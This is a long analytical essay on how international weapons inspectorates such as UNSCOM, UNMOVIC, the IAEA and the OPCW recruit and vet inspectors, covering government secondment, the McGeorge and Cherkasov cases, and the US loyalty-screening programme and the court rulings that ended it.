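The other reason was haste. The Security Council's ceasefire resolution of 3 April 1991 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons and UNSCOM 120 days to produce a plan for long-term monitoring. The Secretary-General reported the rules for UNSCOM's personnel to the Council on 18 April. There was no existing body of international missile and chemical weapons inspectors to transfer. Ekéus (2023), in *Iraq Disarmed*, found only one precedent for his commission, the Allied body that supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War.

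Borrowing from governments solved both problems. It gave UNSCOM people whose knowledge of weapons complemented the IAEA's knowledge of nuclear materials. According to Buchanan, governments also shared satellite photographs, intelligence and access to defectors, to a degree unthinkable two years earlier. He called UNSCOM an experiment that "did wonders" but doubted that anyone could repeat it, partly because of the later allegations about sharing information. UNSCOM's access to government expertise is not in serious doubt, although Ekéus and Buchanan both had reasons to think well of UNSCOM.

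Relying on governments to supply inspectors had a drawback for UNSCOM, because some of those governments badly wanted to know what was happening inside Iraq. When allegations of espionage emerged, UNSCOM could not answer that its professionals were UN employees, since most were not.

### The General Assembly's limits

By then the General Assembly had begun to restrict the use of government-paid personnel across the UN. Developing countries pressed for the restrictions, while the European Union had defended the practice, pointing out that several Assembly resolutions had encouraged it. The two sides agreed on a compromise in September 1997, which the Assembly passed without a vote as resolution 51/243, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997).

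The resolution limits type II gratis personnel to two uses. They may provide expertise that the UN lacks, for very specialized functions and a limited period, once the budget has been approved. They may also give urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded task while the Assembly decides how much money the task needs. Departments may not seek gratis personnel for financial reasons. The Assembly also wanted the selection to draw on as wide a range of countries as possible. Otherwise, a government that can afford to provide free staff could gain a larger presence in the secretariat.

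The United Nations then set out the administrative rules in an instruction, *Gratis personnel* (1999). If a department drawing up a budget expects to need outside experts, it must tell all member states and give them two months to nominate people. Specialists may initially serve for up to a year. Gratis personnel generally may not supervise UN staff, and they may not take a UN secretariat post until six months after they leave, which makes it harder for a government to use a free placement as a way into a permanent job.

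Gratis personnel are not UN staff, so Article 100 does not directly cover them. Instead, they sign an undertaking not to seek or accept instructions from any government about their work. They also promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone outside the UN, including their own government, without permission, and this duty continues after they leave. Their government agrees to ensure, "as appropriate", that they comply. But the model agreement has no clause matching the duty that Article 100 places on states.

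Discipline is a weaker point. The UN can dismiss gratis personnel for misconduct with a month's notice. To remove someone sooner, it must report the breach to the government that supplied the person and seek its agreement, although it can bar the person from UN buildings in the meantime. Any further punishment is up to the employer. If an inspector had been leaking secrets to that employer, the UN would be asking it to punish a leak it had benefited from.

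None of these restrictions applied to UNSCOM, where divided loyalty could do unusual damage. In 1997 the Belgian delegate, speaking for the European Union, warned that the new limits must not jeopardize UNSCOM's work in Iraq, and the 1999 instruction expressly exempted its personnel.

### UNMOVIC changes the paymaster

The Security Council wanted the staff of UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, to be international civil servants under Article 100. In his organizational plan of April 2000, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, contrasted this with UNSCOM's reliance on people whom governments seconded and paid (United Nations, 2000). Most of the new staff would be UN employees. Extra specialists would come from rosters and would have to complete UNMOVIC's training before working for it under UN contracts. Experts paid by governments could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express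 approval.

UNMOVIC hired some of UNSCOM's former staff, including Buchanan. About two thirds of the old professional staff had already left, and those who remained on government contracts could compete for the new positions. Blix's plan described a mixture of renewal and continuity, which was sensible because the earlier staff knew Iraq's programmes and how it hid them. As a result, some of the people whom governments had originally chosen now worked directly for the UN.

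Governments did lose some control. On 21 October 2002, a member of the British Parliament asked how many UK nationals worked for UNMOVIC. Foreign Office minister Mike O'Brien replied that there were seven full-time "as far as we are aware", plus one on a short contract to train potential inspectors. UNMOVIC recruited its staff directly and did not have to tell the British government which Britons it hired, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. A few years earlier, the Foreign Office chose UNSCOM's staff and paid their salaries.

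Under the new contracts, Article 100 now protected the inspectors as well as binding them. UNMOVIC could extend a direct recruit's contract or promote them without asking a ministry, and no government could remove an inspector by stopping their pay. An inspected state could also check more easily who formally employed the inspectors.

Payment is only one source of influence. The UN paid Yakimetz throughout his secondment, but this did not reduce Moscow's influence over his next contract. Changing who pays an inspector doesn't change the inspector's nationality or friendships, or the home state's power over its citizens and their families. It may not change the inspector's career plans either. A specialist on a three-month UN contract who hopes to return to a government laboratory has much the same reason to stay on good terms with that laboratory as someone on secondment.

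Direct recruitment also leaves the organization to do its own background checks, because a government cannot vouch for inspectors it does not know have been hired. UNMOVIC turned out to have an inspector whose background nobody had checked. UNMOVIC's record is too short to settle whether its approach worked better. Ekéus notes that it was operational for only about four months before the 2003 war.

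### Expertise that only governments have

Many people who know how to build a missile or a chemical weapon learned while working for a state. An inspectorate that refused government employees might end up with independent inspectors who couldn't recognize a violation. The General Assembly accepted part of this argument when it made an exception for expertise the UN lacks, and Blix made a similar one for UNMOVIC.

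The argument for secondment is strongest at the start of an emergency. UNSCOM had to begin within weeks, and it would probably have failed if it had advertised posts and trained applicants first. The argument is much weaker for a permanent body, because experts can change employers. The OPCW employs its own inspectors, and UNMOVIC planned to train specialists before it needed them. The UN's 1999 rules could be a workable compromise for new tasks. They allow gratis personnel to fill the gap until six months after the expected approval of a budget, and they require the UN to recruit staff to replace them as soon as it has the money.

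Experts recruited directly still have ties from their earlier work. The IAEA chose Maurizio Zifferero to lead its nuclear inspections in Iraq. He had worked for Italy's atomic energy commission and had spent more than a decade helping Iraq with its civilian nuclear programme. Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, considered this experience an advantage. Critics in the press thought it made Zifferero biased, which Ekéus disputed. Putting him on an international payroll could not have resolved the disagreement, because the ties that worried his critics came from the work that had made him an expert.

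## Security screening by international organizations

Because UNMOVIC recruited its inspectors directly, it was responsible for checking their backgrounds, and it acknowledged that it did not do so. Current hiring information published by the IAEA, the OPCW and the UN Secretariat suggests that they focus on whether candidates are qualified.

### From diplomas to full vetting

In the simplest check, a recruiter confirms the candidate's identity and asks universities and past employers to verify the candidate's degrees and jobs. References add the opinions of people who know the candidate's work, although the candidate usually chooses them. A criminal record check can reveal only convictions that a state has recorded and is willing to disclose.

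Someone can pass all of these checks and still be open to bribery or pressure, so investigators also examine finances and foreign contacts. They look for debts that would make a bribe tempting, income that a salary can't explain, and relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Full vetting adds interviews with the candidate, and often with people who know them, so that an investigator can follow up gaps and contradictions. Some employers repeat the checks during service, because a person who was solvent and content when hired may be in debt or unhappy five years later.

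### What the organizations disclose

According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, a page for job applicants, the agency verifies degrees and employment history before it appoints anyone, and confirms that the university is accredited. It also checks the references of candidates under closer consideration, but won't contact a current employer if the candidate objects. Many employers do the same, but it lets candidates exclude the people who know most about their present work. The page contains nothing about criminal records, finances or security. In a recruitment leaflet, the IAEA tells successful candidates that they will receive a start date once "cleared for employment", without explaining what this involves. The clearance may be only a medical examination and paperwork.

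The OPCW's *Recruitment Information* covers deadlines, contract lengths and a six-month probationary period, but doesn't mention a security check. A vacancy notice for OPCW inspectors calls for munitions specialists with experience in bomb disposal and "weapons intelligence", a military speciality that involves studying recovered weapons. Many people with that background have probably held a security clearance in their home country, but the OPCW's recruitment terms don't indicate whether it asks applicants about clearances.

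The UN Secretariat asks applicants whether they have ever committed a crime or been prosecuted for one, and whether they have taken part in violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The rule comes from a page of the UN's staff selection manual, *Crimes or violation of human rights or humanitarian laws*, last modified in 2021. The page doesn't specify whether anyone checks the answers against police records. Without that check, the UN would mostly identify applicants who disclose something themselves.

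The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, discloses more about its screening. It is not an inspectorate or part of the UN, but it also holds information that governments want. A vacancy notice from the ICC (2017) required the successful candidate to undergo a "Personnel Security Clearance", which is the court's own check rather than a government clearance. In September 2026 the court advertised for an officer to help run its screening. That notice, *Requisition ID 24534* (2026), lists reference checks, verification of degrees and licences, research in public sources, and interviews where the screeners need more information. The clearance also includes a criminal record check.

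The table shows which checks appear in these recruitment documents.

| Check | Published practice |
|---|---|
| Qualifications and work history | The IAEA and the ICC verify them |
| References | The IAEA and the ICC check them |
| Criminal record | The ICC checks it; the UN Secretariat asks applicants to declare offences |
| Finances and foreign contacts | Not listed by any of the four |
| Interviews about a candidate's background | The ICC holds them where required |
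| Repeated checks during service | Not listed by any of the four |

The organizations may do more screening than these gaps suggest. The UN page covers only offences, and the Secretariat may well check degrees and references under other rules. The IAEA and the OPCW also have a reason not to disclose any security checks on inspectors, since publishing a procedure helps spies prepare for it. But checks that an inspected state doesn't know about can't reassure it.

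### An unchecked inspector at UNMOVIC

In November 2002, as UNMOVIC's inspections in Iraq were beginning, munitions analyst Jack McGeorge was in New York waiting to join them. He was a former US Marine and Secret Service specialist who ran a company selling anti-bioterrorism products to governments. The Washington Post searched public websites and found that he had held leading positions in sadomasochist clubs, which he had not tried to hide. The UN then acknowledged that it had not checked his background, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Include Man With Leadership Role in Sex Fetish Clubs*.

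A UN spokesman said that McGeorge belonged to a group recommended by the US State Department. The State Department replied that it had only forwarded names for consideration. McGeorge said that a State Department official had invited him to apply. The UN could therefore assume that Washington had vouched for him, even though Washington denied doing so for any candidate.

CNN's *Weapons Inspectors Not in Field Today* (2002) reported that none of UNMOVIC's other inspectors had gone through a formal background check either. A UN official told the network that exhaustive checks on everyone were impossible, and the UN did not intend to change how it hired. CNN also reported that all candidates came through their own governments, but according to the Los Angeles Times, governments had recommended half of the first 100 inspectors and the other half had applied directly. If the Times was right, about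 50 inspectors had neither a formal background check nor a government's recommendation.

UNMOVIC spokesman Ewen Buchanan said that because people applied from many countries, the UN did not "have the capability" to do background checks. The UN had no power to open bank records or interview neighbours in dozens of countries, but it could have searched the web, as the newspaper did.

McGeorge offered to resign, but Hans Blix considered him a competent technical expert and kept him. Buchanan called McGeorge's private life irrelevant to the job, which seems right. An inspector's secrets matter mainly because someone could use them for blackmail, and McGeorge had been open about his private life. UNMOVIC did not know whether any of his colleagues had secrets that could be used to blackmail them.

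### A false Brazilian at the International Criminal Court

Some screening might not detect an intelligence officer using a false identity. In April 2022 the Netherlands refused entry to a man who had flown in from Brazil to start an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC). His papers were in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian born in 1989, but the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2022), identified him as Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov, a Russian born in 1985 who worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. AIVD informed the court and reported him to the immigration authorities, who put him on the first flight back. The ICC was then investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia.

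Cherkasov was an "illegal", an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity with no visible link to his government. The head of the Dutch intelligence service told Reuters that the operation had taken years and "cost a lot of time, energy and money" (*Netherlands says Russian spy caught seeking war crimes court internship*, Cyprus Mail, 2022). Police arrested him on his return to Brazil, where a court sentenced him in July 2022 to 15 years in prison for fraud.

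An FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov* quotes a message that Cherkasov drafted for his handlers in March 2022: "Passed the security checks of ICC". He expected to work unpaid at the International Criminal Court (ICC) for six months as a junior analyst. Cherkasov had a motive to impress his superiors, and the ICC has not made public what it checked in his case, but it had accepted him.

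The affidavit helps explain how he could have passed. He had obtained his identity documents by fraud, but Brazilian authorities had issued them, so a screener would have seen official papers. His American degree was also real. He could get a reference from a man who had worked for the Russian consulate in Brazil and had written to a Canadian university that Ferreira used to work for him as a travel consultant. A criminal record check on Ferreira would probably have found little, since Ferreira had existed only on paper for most of his supposed life.

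The evidence against his story was in Brazil. The woman named on his birth certificate as his mother had died in 2010. Her death certificate listed no children, and a close relative had never heard of any. He had also received more than $21,000 between 2016 and 2019 from the man with the consulate job. A financial check might have raised questions about this money, but the court would have needed records from banks and transfer companies in several countries.

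Even as an intern, Cherkasov could have entered the ICC's building, used its computer systems, looked for people to recruit as sources and perhaps influenced cases, according to the AIVD. An inspectorate that vetted its inspectors carefully but admitted interns and contractors based only on their CVs could be infiltrated in the same way. The ICC now recruits only nationals of its member states and of states that are joining. This rule would exclude someone who applied as a Russian, because Russia is not a member, but it would not have excluded Cherkasov, who applied as a citizen of Brazil, a member state.

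### What the IAEA advises for nuclear sites

The IAEA recommends much more thorough screening to its member states than it publicly describes for its own staff. Its recommendations are in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a nonbinding 2020 guide to help states and site operators stop people with authorized access from stealing nuclear material or committing sabotage.

The guide recommends that employers verify the identity and documents of anyone applying for a job that requires access to a nuclear site, and assess their "trustworthiness", meaning their integrity, honesty and reliability. For this they may review criminal, financial and medical records, social media, past work and what colleagues have noticed. They look for reasons someone might turn against the site, such as debt, a grievance, addiction, an "ideology of concern" or anything that would expose the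 person to coercion. They should repeat the assessment during employment, more often and more thoroughly for people with greater access. For example, a network administrator should face stricter checks than someone in human resources. An employee whose circumstances change may temporarily lose some access.

The 2020 guide gave few details on how to run such a programme. The IAEA's *The Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (2020) outlined a separate manual that would include criteria for granting access, an appeals process and advice on foreign personnel and interns. The IAEA aimed to publish the manual in 2023 but took about three years longer. Booksellers give July 2026 as the publication date of the finished 52-page guide, *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme for Nuclear Security* (2026). According to the publisher's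 summary, it covers initial assessments, continued monitoring, and access to sensitive information and digital assets, including remote access.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the IAEA. A nuclear worker may be able to steal plutonium or disable a safety system, while an international inspector mostly takes away information. States also have police forces and can pass laws requiring checks on job applicants. But the IAEA guide counts people with access to sensitive information as potential insiders. It also tells operators to consider visiting inspectors from regulatory bodies and other authorities as possible threats. This reasoning appears to apply to the IAEA's own inspectors as well.

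The guide recommends escorting people who have not been assessed when they are in sensitive areas. An escort can keep a visitor away from equipment and locked rooms, but is much less useful against an inspector whose job is to look closely and remember what they see.

### Why organizations can't do what states do

International organizations have no intelligence services, and public sources can't replace them. The FBI used a number from Cherkasov's phone, which Brazilian police had seized, to find photographs of him in military-style clothing on a public Russian social network. One page had an old picture tagged with his real name. A screener who started from his cover name, Ferreira, would have had no reason to look at those pages. The ICC depended on its host country to stop him.

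Organizations also lack access to police, tax and bank records unless the states and companies that hold them choose to release them. If a government has planted a candidate, the organization may have to ask that government's own police whether the candidate has a criminal record. Privacy law also limits what an organization can look into, and according to the IAEA's guide, national laws may restrict even identity checks. An organization that recruits worldwide may therefore learn a lot about one candidate and almost nothing about another, although it asked the same questions about both.

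Lack of money is a weaker explanation for limited vetting than the number of applicants suggests. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports 50,528 applications in the two years to June 2025, too many to vet, but an organization needs to vet only the people it is about to let in. Over the same two years, the IAEA made 175 appointments to regular professional posts and took on 311 interns, fewer than five people a week in total. Even with consultants added, a small office could probably handle basic vetting at that rate, though it would have to compete with other needs for funds. The IAEA had 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts vacant in June 2025, partly because budget constraints had delayed recruitment.

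The most awkward obstacle to screening is the need to treat nationalities equally. The IAEA's Statute puts competence and integrity first in hiring, but it also requires the agency to recruit from as many countries as it reasonably can. In June 2025 its regular professional staff came from 108 member states and included 39 Chinese, seven Iranians and one Israeli. If the agency vetted Iranians more strictly than Austrians, Iran would call it discrimination, and most of the burden would indeed fall on honest Iranian applicants. Equal vetting, however, would direct most of the agency's effort at people whose governments had little interest in spying on the state in question.

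The screeners would have nationalities too, so a candidate might have to hand over medical and bank records to a citizen of a rival country, who might also be working for an intelligence service. The vetting files would be a valuable target because they would show which inspectors had debts or something to hide.

### A worked example

Even good screening misses some agents and casts suspicion on honest people. Suppose an inspectorate screens 300 candidates, 3 of whom are agents of a government, and the screening flags 60% of the agents and 5% of the honest candidates.

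| | Candidates | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Honest people | 297 | 14.85 | 282.15 |
| Total | 300 | 16.65 | 283.35 |

On average, the screening flags about 17 people, of whom about 15 are honest and 2 are agents, and misses about 1 agent. Most of the people flagged are honest because honest candidates outnumber agents by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate affects many of them. The inspectorate can reject everyone it flags and lose the honest candidates among them, or investigate further, which requires records and interviews that international organizations find hard to get.

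The screening cuts the share of agents from 1 in 100 candidates to about 1 in 236 of those who pass, but one agent may be enough to carry a secret home. If each agent's chance of detection is independent of the others', at least one of the three gets through 78% of the time. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% would reduce that to 27%, which is still a serious risk. Fewer false alarms would make a flag more reliable. If the screening flagged only 1% of honest people, about 2 of the roughly 5 candidates it flagged would be agents.

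The real rates and the real number of agents are unknown. The head of the Dutch service said it was rare to arrest an intelligence officer of Cherkasov's calibre, according to DutchNews (2022), but his agency also says illegals often remain undetected. Few arrests are therefore weak evidence that there are few agents. A 60% detection rate is probably too high for someone with years of training and official papers. Repeating the same checks would not help much against such a person, because a cover story that has worked once will probably work again. Repeated checks are more useful for detecting people who were honest at the start but later ran into debt or came under pressure.

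### Officers with nothing to hide

Cherkasov had to lie about his name, his parents and his childhood, and an investigator might have caught any of those lies. A seconded inspector who intends to help the home state needs to tell far fewer. For example, a defence ministry might openly lend a missile engineer to an inspectorate. The engineer's name and degree would be real, the engineer would have no debts or convictions, and former colleagues would honestly praise the engineer's reliability. If asked about loyalties, the engineer could truthfully say that they love their country and expect to return to the ministry.

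A screener would find nothing troubling about the engineer. Most of the warning signs in the IAEA's guide, such as debt, grievances and addiction, suggest that something has gone wrong in a person's life, but the engineer has a good career and a contented family. Patriotism could perhaps count as an ideology of concern, but that standard would exclude almost every candidate if it were applied evenly. A check on foreign contacts would show that the engineer regularly talks to the defence ministry, which is normal for a seconded official.

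A screener could directly ask an engineer seconded from a government ministry whether they would pass secrets to it. An engineer who had already agreed to do so would need to lie only once, and no record would contradict the answer. Many others would sincerely say no, and no test at hiring can detect a decision they haven't made yet. The ministry may not ask until three years later, when the engineer has seen something it wants as an inspector, and the engineer may then see answering as an ordinary duty to an employer rather than a betrayal.

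Better screening would therefore help most against impostors, criminals and people under pressure, and much less against an honest official who believes that the home state has a right to know. That official's government may have vetted them more thoroughly than any international organization could, but it will have been checking for loyalty to itself.

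## Vetting by governments

Governments can open police files, compel banks to hand over records and send investigators to interview a candidate's neighbours. Since international organizations can do little of this, they could ask each inspector's home state to do the vetting for them. There is a problem with that solution, which one can set out as an argument:

1. Thorough vetting needs a state's records and investigators.
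2. The state that has them is usually the inspector's home state.
3. The home state is also the likeliest recipient of any secrets the inspector leaks.
4. A home-state clearance therefore certifies that the inspector is loyal to the wrong party.

### How strong the argument is

Thorough vetting requires a state, but not necessarily the home state. Dutch intelligence identified Cherkasov, an officer Russia had sent to get into the ICC by posing as a Brazilian, with papers issued by Brazil.

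Most people study, borrow money and get into trouble in their own country, so their home state usually has the best records on them. This is less true of specialists who have spent decades abroad. A government may also refuse to help. When Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, asked the US government to help him find qualified Americans, it declined because it did not want to appear to influence his choices. A Liberian delegate read out Lie's account at the UN General Assembly's *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953).

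The most likely recipient of a leak depends on the inspector and the secret. For a missile engineer on loan from a defence ministry that builds missiles, it is probably the home state. But an inspector could also sell secrets to a company or a third country, which the home state would usually want to prevent.

When a home state vets an inspector, the inspected state learns only that the candidate passed. The vetting can reveal debts, convictions and contacts with other countries' intelligence services, which lowers the risk of leaks to anyone other than the home state. It does not protect against leaks to the home state itself and may make them more likely, because a government that controls the vetting can favour candidates who would agree to report back.

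### Americans at the United Nations

The most extensive test of vetting by a home government began in New York in 1952. A US Senate subcommittee on internal security questioned American employees of the UN about Communist Party membership, and a number of them refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination. A federal grand jury was investigating the same staff. American soldiers were fighting in Korea at the time, and many Americans feared that communists had infiltrated the US government.

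Lie told the General Assembly that he had received no help from Washington in checking Americans until 1949. His staff had hired quickly in the early years, often without adequate information. Yet most of the Americans whose loyalty came into question in the Senate hearings had come to the UN from US government jobs, with no adverse report from any government source.

Lie at first believed he had no authority to dismiss anyone for being a communist, according to the U.S. State Department's *Circular airgram* of February 1953. He asked three jurists for advice, and in November 1952 they told him it was of the first importance to keep out or remove any American he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged, was engaging, or was likely to engage in subversion against the United States. Lie then dismissed staff who had refused to answer the subcommittee's questions.

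The UN Administrative Tribunal undermined the jurists' advice in 1953, when it ruled in favour of 11 of the 21 dismissed employees who had appealed to it. The General Assembly was reluctant to pay the compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that it had to. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat*, a 1976 article on the UN's staffing problems, reports that the UN's Legal Counsel later advised against relying on the jurists' report at all, partly because the tribunal had invalidated some of its conclusions.

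The Assembly debated the affair in spring 1953. Britain wanted to balance the independence of the secretariat against the security of member states, especially those that host UN offices. Liberia's delegate, Mr. Cooper, argued that each state must be the sole judge of its own citizens' loyalty, but also that the Secretary-General could not have a different staff policy for each nationality. These two positions are hard to combine, because if every government judges its own nationals and the UN acts on the results, the UN will in practice have a different policy for each member state.

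### Executive Order 10422

President Truman issued Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953. It covered every American the UN employed or was considering hiring, and other organizations could join by agreement. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, amended the order in June to create the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board.

*Executive Order 10422* (1953), in the Office of the Federal Register's text with amendments up to 1978, sets out the US vetting procedure. The UN sent each name to the State Department. Officials searched government files, including the FBI's, and if they found anything "derogatory" the FBI carried out a full investigation. The Loyalty Board then offered the person a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses, subject to national security limits. The Board wrote an opinion, which the Secretary of State passed to the Secretary-General,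 who was free to ignore it.

Under the order, the Board had to decide whether the evidence left reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government. It could consider espionage, sabotage, advocacy of revolution, and whether a former US official had served another government's interests over American ones.

An international inspectorate needs to know whether its staff will put their duty to the organization above their national loyalties. The International Civil Service Advisory Board's *Report on Standards of Conduct in the International Civil Service* (1954), the first version of the UN system's code of conduct, required officials to do so when the two conflicted, and to resign if they could not accept this. It also treated any activity aimed at overthrowing a government by force as among the gravest forms of misconduct. The UN therefore had its own reasons to exclude actual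 saboteurs, but none to require loyalty to the US government.

The order also let the Board send derogatory information to the UN at any stage, even before the person had a chance to answer it. The Board may have been more careful in practice. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, the Board's chairman ruled that it would not send the UN a summary of derogatory material if favourable information had outweighed that material and the Board had granted clearance.

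### Duberg and Leff

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) took part in the programme. Peter Duberg, an American, had worked there since 1949 on a fixed-term contract that ran until the end of 1954. The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956) recounts his case. In February 1953 he received a loyalty questionnaire from the American representative to UNESCO and did not answer it, and a year later he ignored another from the Loyalty Board. In June 1954 the Board invited him to appear before it at the US embassy in Paris. In July he told UNESCO's Director-General that he would not appear, for reasons of conscience.

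A week earlier, the Director-General had announced one-year renewals for all professional staff whose contracts were about to expire, if UNESCO needed them and they met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. In August he told Duberg that he would not get a renewal. Nobody disputed Duberg's efficiency or competence. But the Director-General said that by refusing to appear, Duberg had passed up a chance to dispel suspicions about himself, and that this was inconsistent with the integrity UNESCO required. A majority of UNESCO's internal appeals board disagreed, but the Director-General kept to his decision.

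Three Americans, Duberg, David Leff and Mrs. Wilcox, took UNESCO to the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The tribunal ruled for all three on 26 April 1955, and for a fourth, Mrs. Bernstein, in October. In *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955), it considered mainly what integrity means and whether an official has a duty to dispel suspicion. It distinguished integrity from loyalty to a state. It held that refusing to take part in a government's inquiry into one's opinions did not show a lack of integrity, and that the Director-General must not help to carry out a member state's policy towards its own citizens. It awarded compensation.

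UNESCO's executive board challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction before the International Court of Justice. It argued that a fixed-term contract ends when its term does, so not renewing one broke no promise that a tribunal could examine. The Court rejected this by ten votes to three in October 1956. It observed that UN organizations commonly treated fixed-term staff as entitled to be considered for further work, and that the Director-General's general offer could reasonably be read as binding. Staff he excluded from the offer could therefore complain.

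The Court ruled that the tribunal had been entitled to hear the cases and that its judgments stood, but expressly declined to review whether they were right. *An American Paradox*, a conference abstract, therefore overstates the ruling when it describes the Court as having confirmed that the dismissals were illegal. UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, was also an American. According to the abstract, UNESCO removed seven Americans in all and never took them back, even though they won their cases.

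An inspectorate would have some reason to want people like Duberg and Leff, who refused a demand from their own government knowing that refusal might end their careers. This doesn't prove they would have protected a foreign state's secrets, since someone may refuse to discuss politics and still pass on a blueprint. But a system that removes people for refusing their home government's demands selects for compliance with that government, which is the wrong trait in an international inspector.

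### If every state did the same

The tribunal's most important argument comes from the Leff judgment, which Tavadian quotes. If the Director-General had to help one of UNESCO's then 72 member states investigate a citizen whom it accused of disloyalty, the precedent would oblige him to help any other that asked. He would also have to treat an official's opposition to any such inquiry as a reason to withdraw his confidence. The tribunal thought this would leave all international officials uncertain and insecure "in matters touching on conscience", and that UNESCO's founders could not have intended this.

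The argument holds whether or not the American inquiry was fair. Any government could get the organization to remove some of its nationals just by asking them questions they could not in good conscience answer. The government would not have to give instructions about anyone's work, so it would not obviously breach the rule in Article 100.

An organization would find it hard to help only with inquiries that met a decent standard, with a hearing and a lawyer, as the American ones did. In theory this restriction would stop a dictatorship from using the precedent. But the Director-General would have to announce which members' procedures were good enough, and would probably lose the support of those that failed.

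A better reply is that the argument applies to punishing a refusal to discuss politics and does not rule out all cooperation. An organization could accept factual records, such as convictions, from any government, let the candidate respond, and make its own decision without drawing conclusions from such a refusal. If all 72 states supplied records this way, there would be a lot of paperwork, but no state would gain control over its nationals.

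Other states do not seem to have copied the form of the American screening. An American court noted in 1984 that the World Health Organization (WHO) apparently had no loyalty-screening agreement with any other country. Some governments did not need an agreement or questionnaires because they chose the candidates themselves. Lie complained that he had never managed to apply the UN's normal recruitment procedures to Soviet citizens. By the 1970s, according to *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat*, the secretariat apparently gave no serious consideration to Eastern Europeans living abroad unless their governments had put them forward. The tribunal's fear that other states would follow the American example was reasonable, but American screening was a fairly mild form of the control that some governments already had over recruitment.

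### The American courts end the programme

The order stood for three decades before federal courts ruled against it. David Ozonoff, a doctor and health planning expert, applied to work for the WHO, which would not proceed until he had undergone a loyalty check. The FBI had already fully investigated him in 1970, before he wrote a monograph for the organization. He said that the process had invaded his privacy and damaged his reputation, and that the prospect of another check discouraged him from joining organizations and expressing his views.

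The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), held that the order violated the right to free speech when applied to people seeking work at the WHO. Judge Stephen Breyer focused on the order's references to advocating revolution or sedition. The Supreme Court had allowed governments to punish advocacy of force only when it was directed to, and likely to produce, imminent lawless action. The order contained no such limit, so a careful applicant would avoid legal speech. The loyalty findings were advisory, but this did not change the result, because an applicant would reasonably expect not to be hired after a finding of doubtful loyalty.

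The government replied that the president has greater powers in foreign affairs, but Breyer thought its interest was weaker than it would be for a federal employee or a worker in a defence plant. Ozonoff wanted to fight disease for an organization that was not part of the American government, and the government had identified no concrete harm from not investigating him.

William Hinton's case shows how the programme could affect someone it never found disloyal. Hinton, an American farmer and author of several books about China, advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia. The US government cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982. It took about twenty months to answer the 1983 request, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which ran the project, did not hire him that year. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government instead.

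In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), a federal district court in Pennsylvania struck down the whole order and barred the government from enforcing it. The judge found that the order did not define "loyalty" or "derogatory information" and did not require anyone to check whether the information was accurate. It also applied to every post at every participating organization, however harmless the work. Like Breyer, he left open whether the president could regulate such employment at all.

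The government's defence in Hinton's case is the best evidence for the argument about home-state clearances. The government called all Americans working for international organizations "de facto" representatives of the United States. It also warned that an organization might place a disloyal American on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that the team was "fairly representing the interests of the United States". Washington was claiming that its clearance helped organizations find Americans who would represent its interests, although under Article 100 no member of such a team should represent any government's interests.

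The programme led to few open exclusions. By 1963 the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds, according to congressional testimony cited in the judgment, though "in many instances" organizations had decided not to select someone for that reason. According to the National Archives' description of the FBI's files, investigators linked very few people to communist groups, and in 1975 the FBI considered Russian nationals, not Americans, the main problem at the UN. The programme could not address that problem because it vetted only Americans. The court decisions show the US government excluding people but contain no evidence that it used clearances to recruit informants, so the risk that it might also plant people remains an inference.

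Both rulings rest on the American Constitution, so they would not restrain other governments. They also still allow the US government some vetting. A check limited to inspectors with access to dangerous secrets, with precise questions about money, crime and contacts with intelligence services, would avoid most of the defects the judges identified. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still contained the Loyalty Board's rules 26 years after the injunction, but that does not show the Board was still operating.

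### Vetting by the inspected state

The inspected state can also vet inspectors, through a process called designation. The organization proposes an inspector, and the state may accept or refuse that person. The state can privately check the name against its own intelligence files. This partly makes up for the weakness of home-state vetting, because the inspected state has a strong reason to look for ties to the inspector's government.

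Nuclear and chemical inspections have different rules. The table compares the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which most non-nuclear states have signed in some form, with the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What the state learns | Name, nationality, grade and qualifications | Name, nationality, rank, qualifications and experience |
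| Time to answer | 30 days | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
| If the state says nothing | The IAEA has no acceptance to act on | The inspector counts as accepted |
| Must it give reasons? | No | No |
| Objecting later | At any time | At any time, effective after 30 days |
| If refusals obstruct inspections | The Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors | The Director-General can refer the matter to the Executive Council |

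The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state less room to obstruct. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone named on the team. Otherwise, a government could wait to see who was coming and then object to the best chemist. States that have adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens inspectors' access, have three months to reject an inspector, who is considered accepted if they don't respond.

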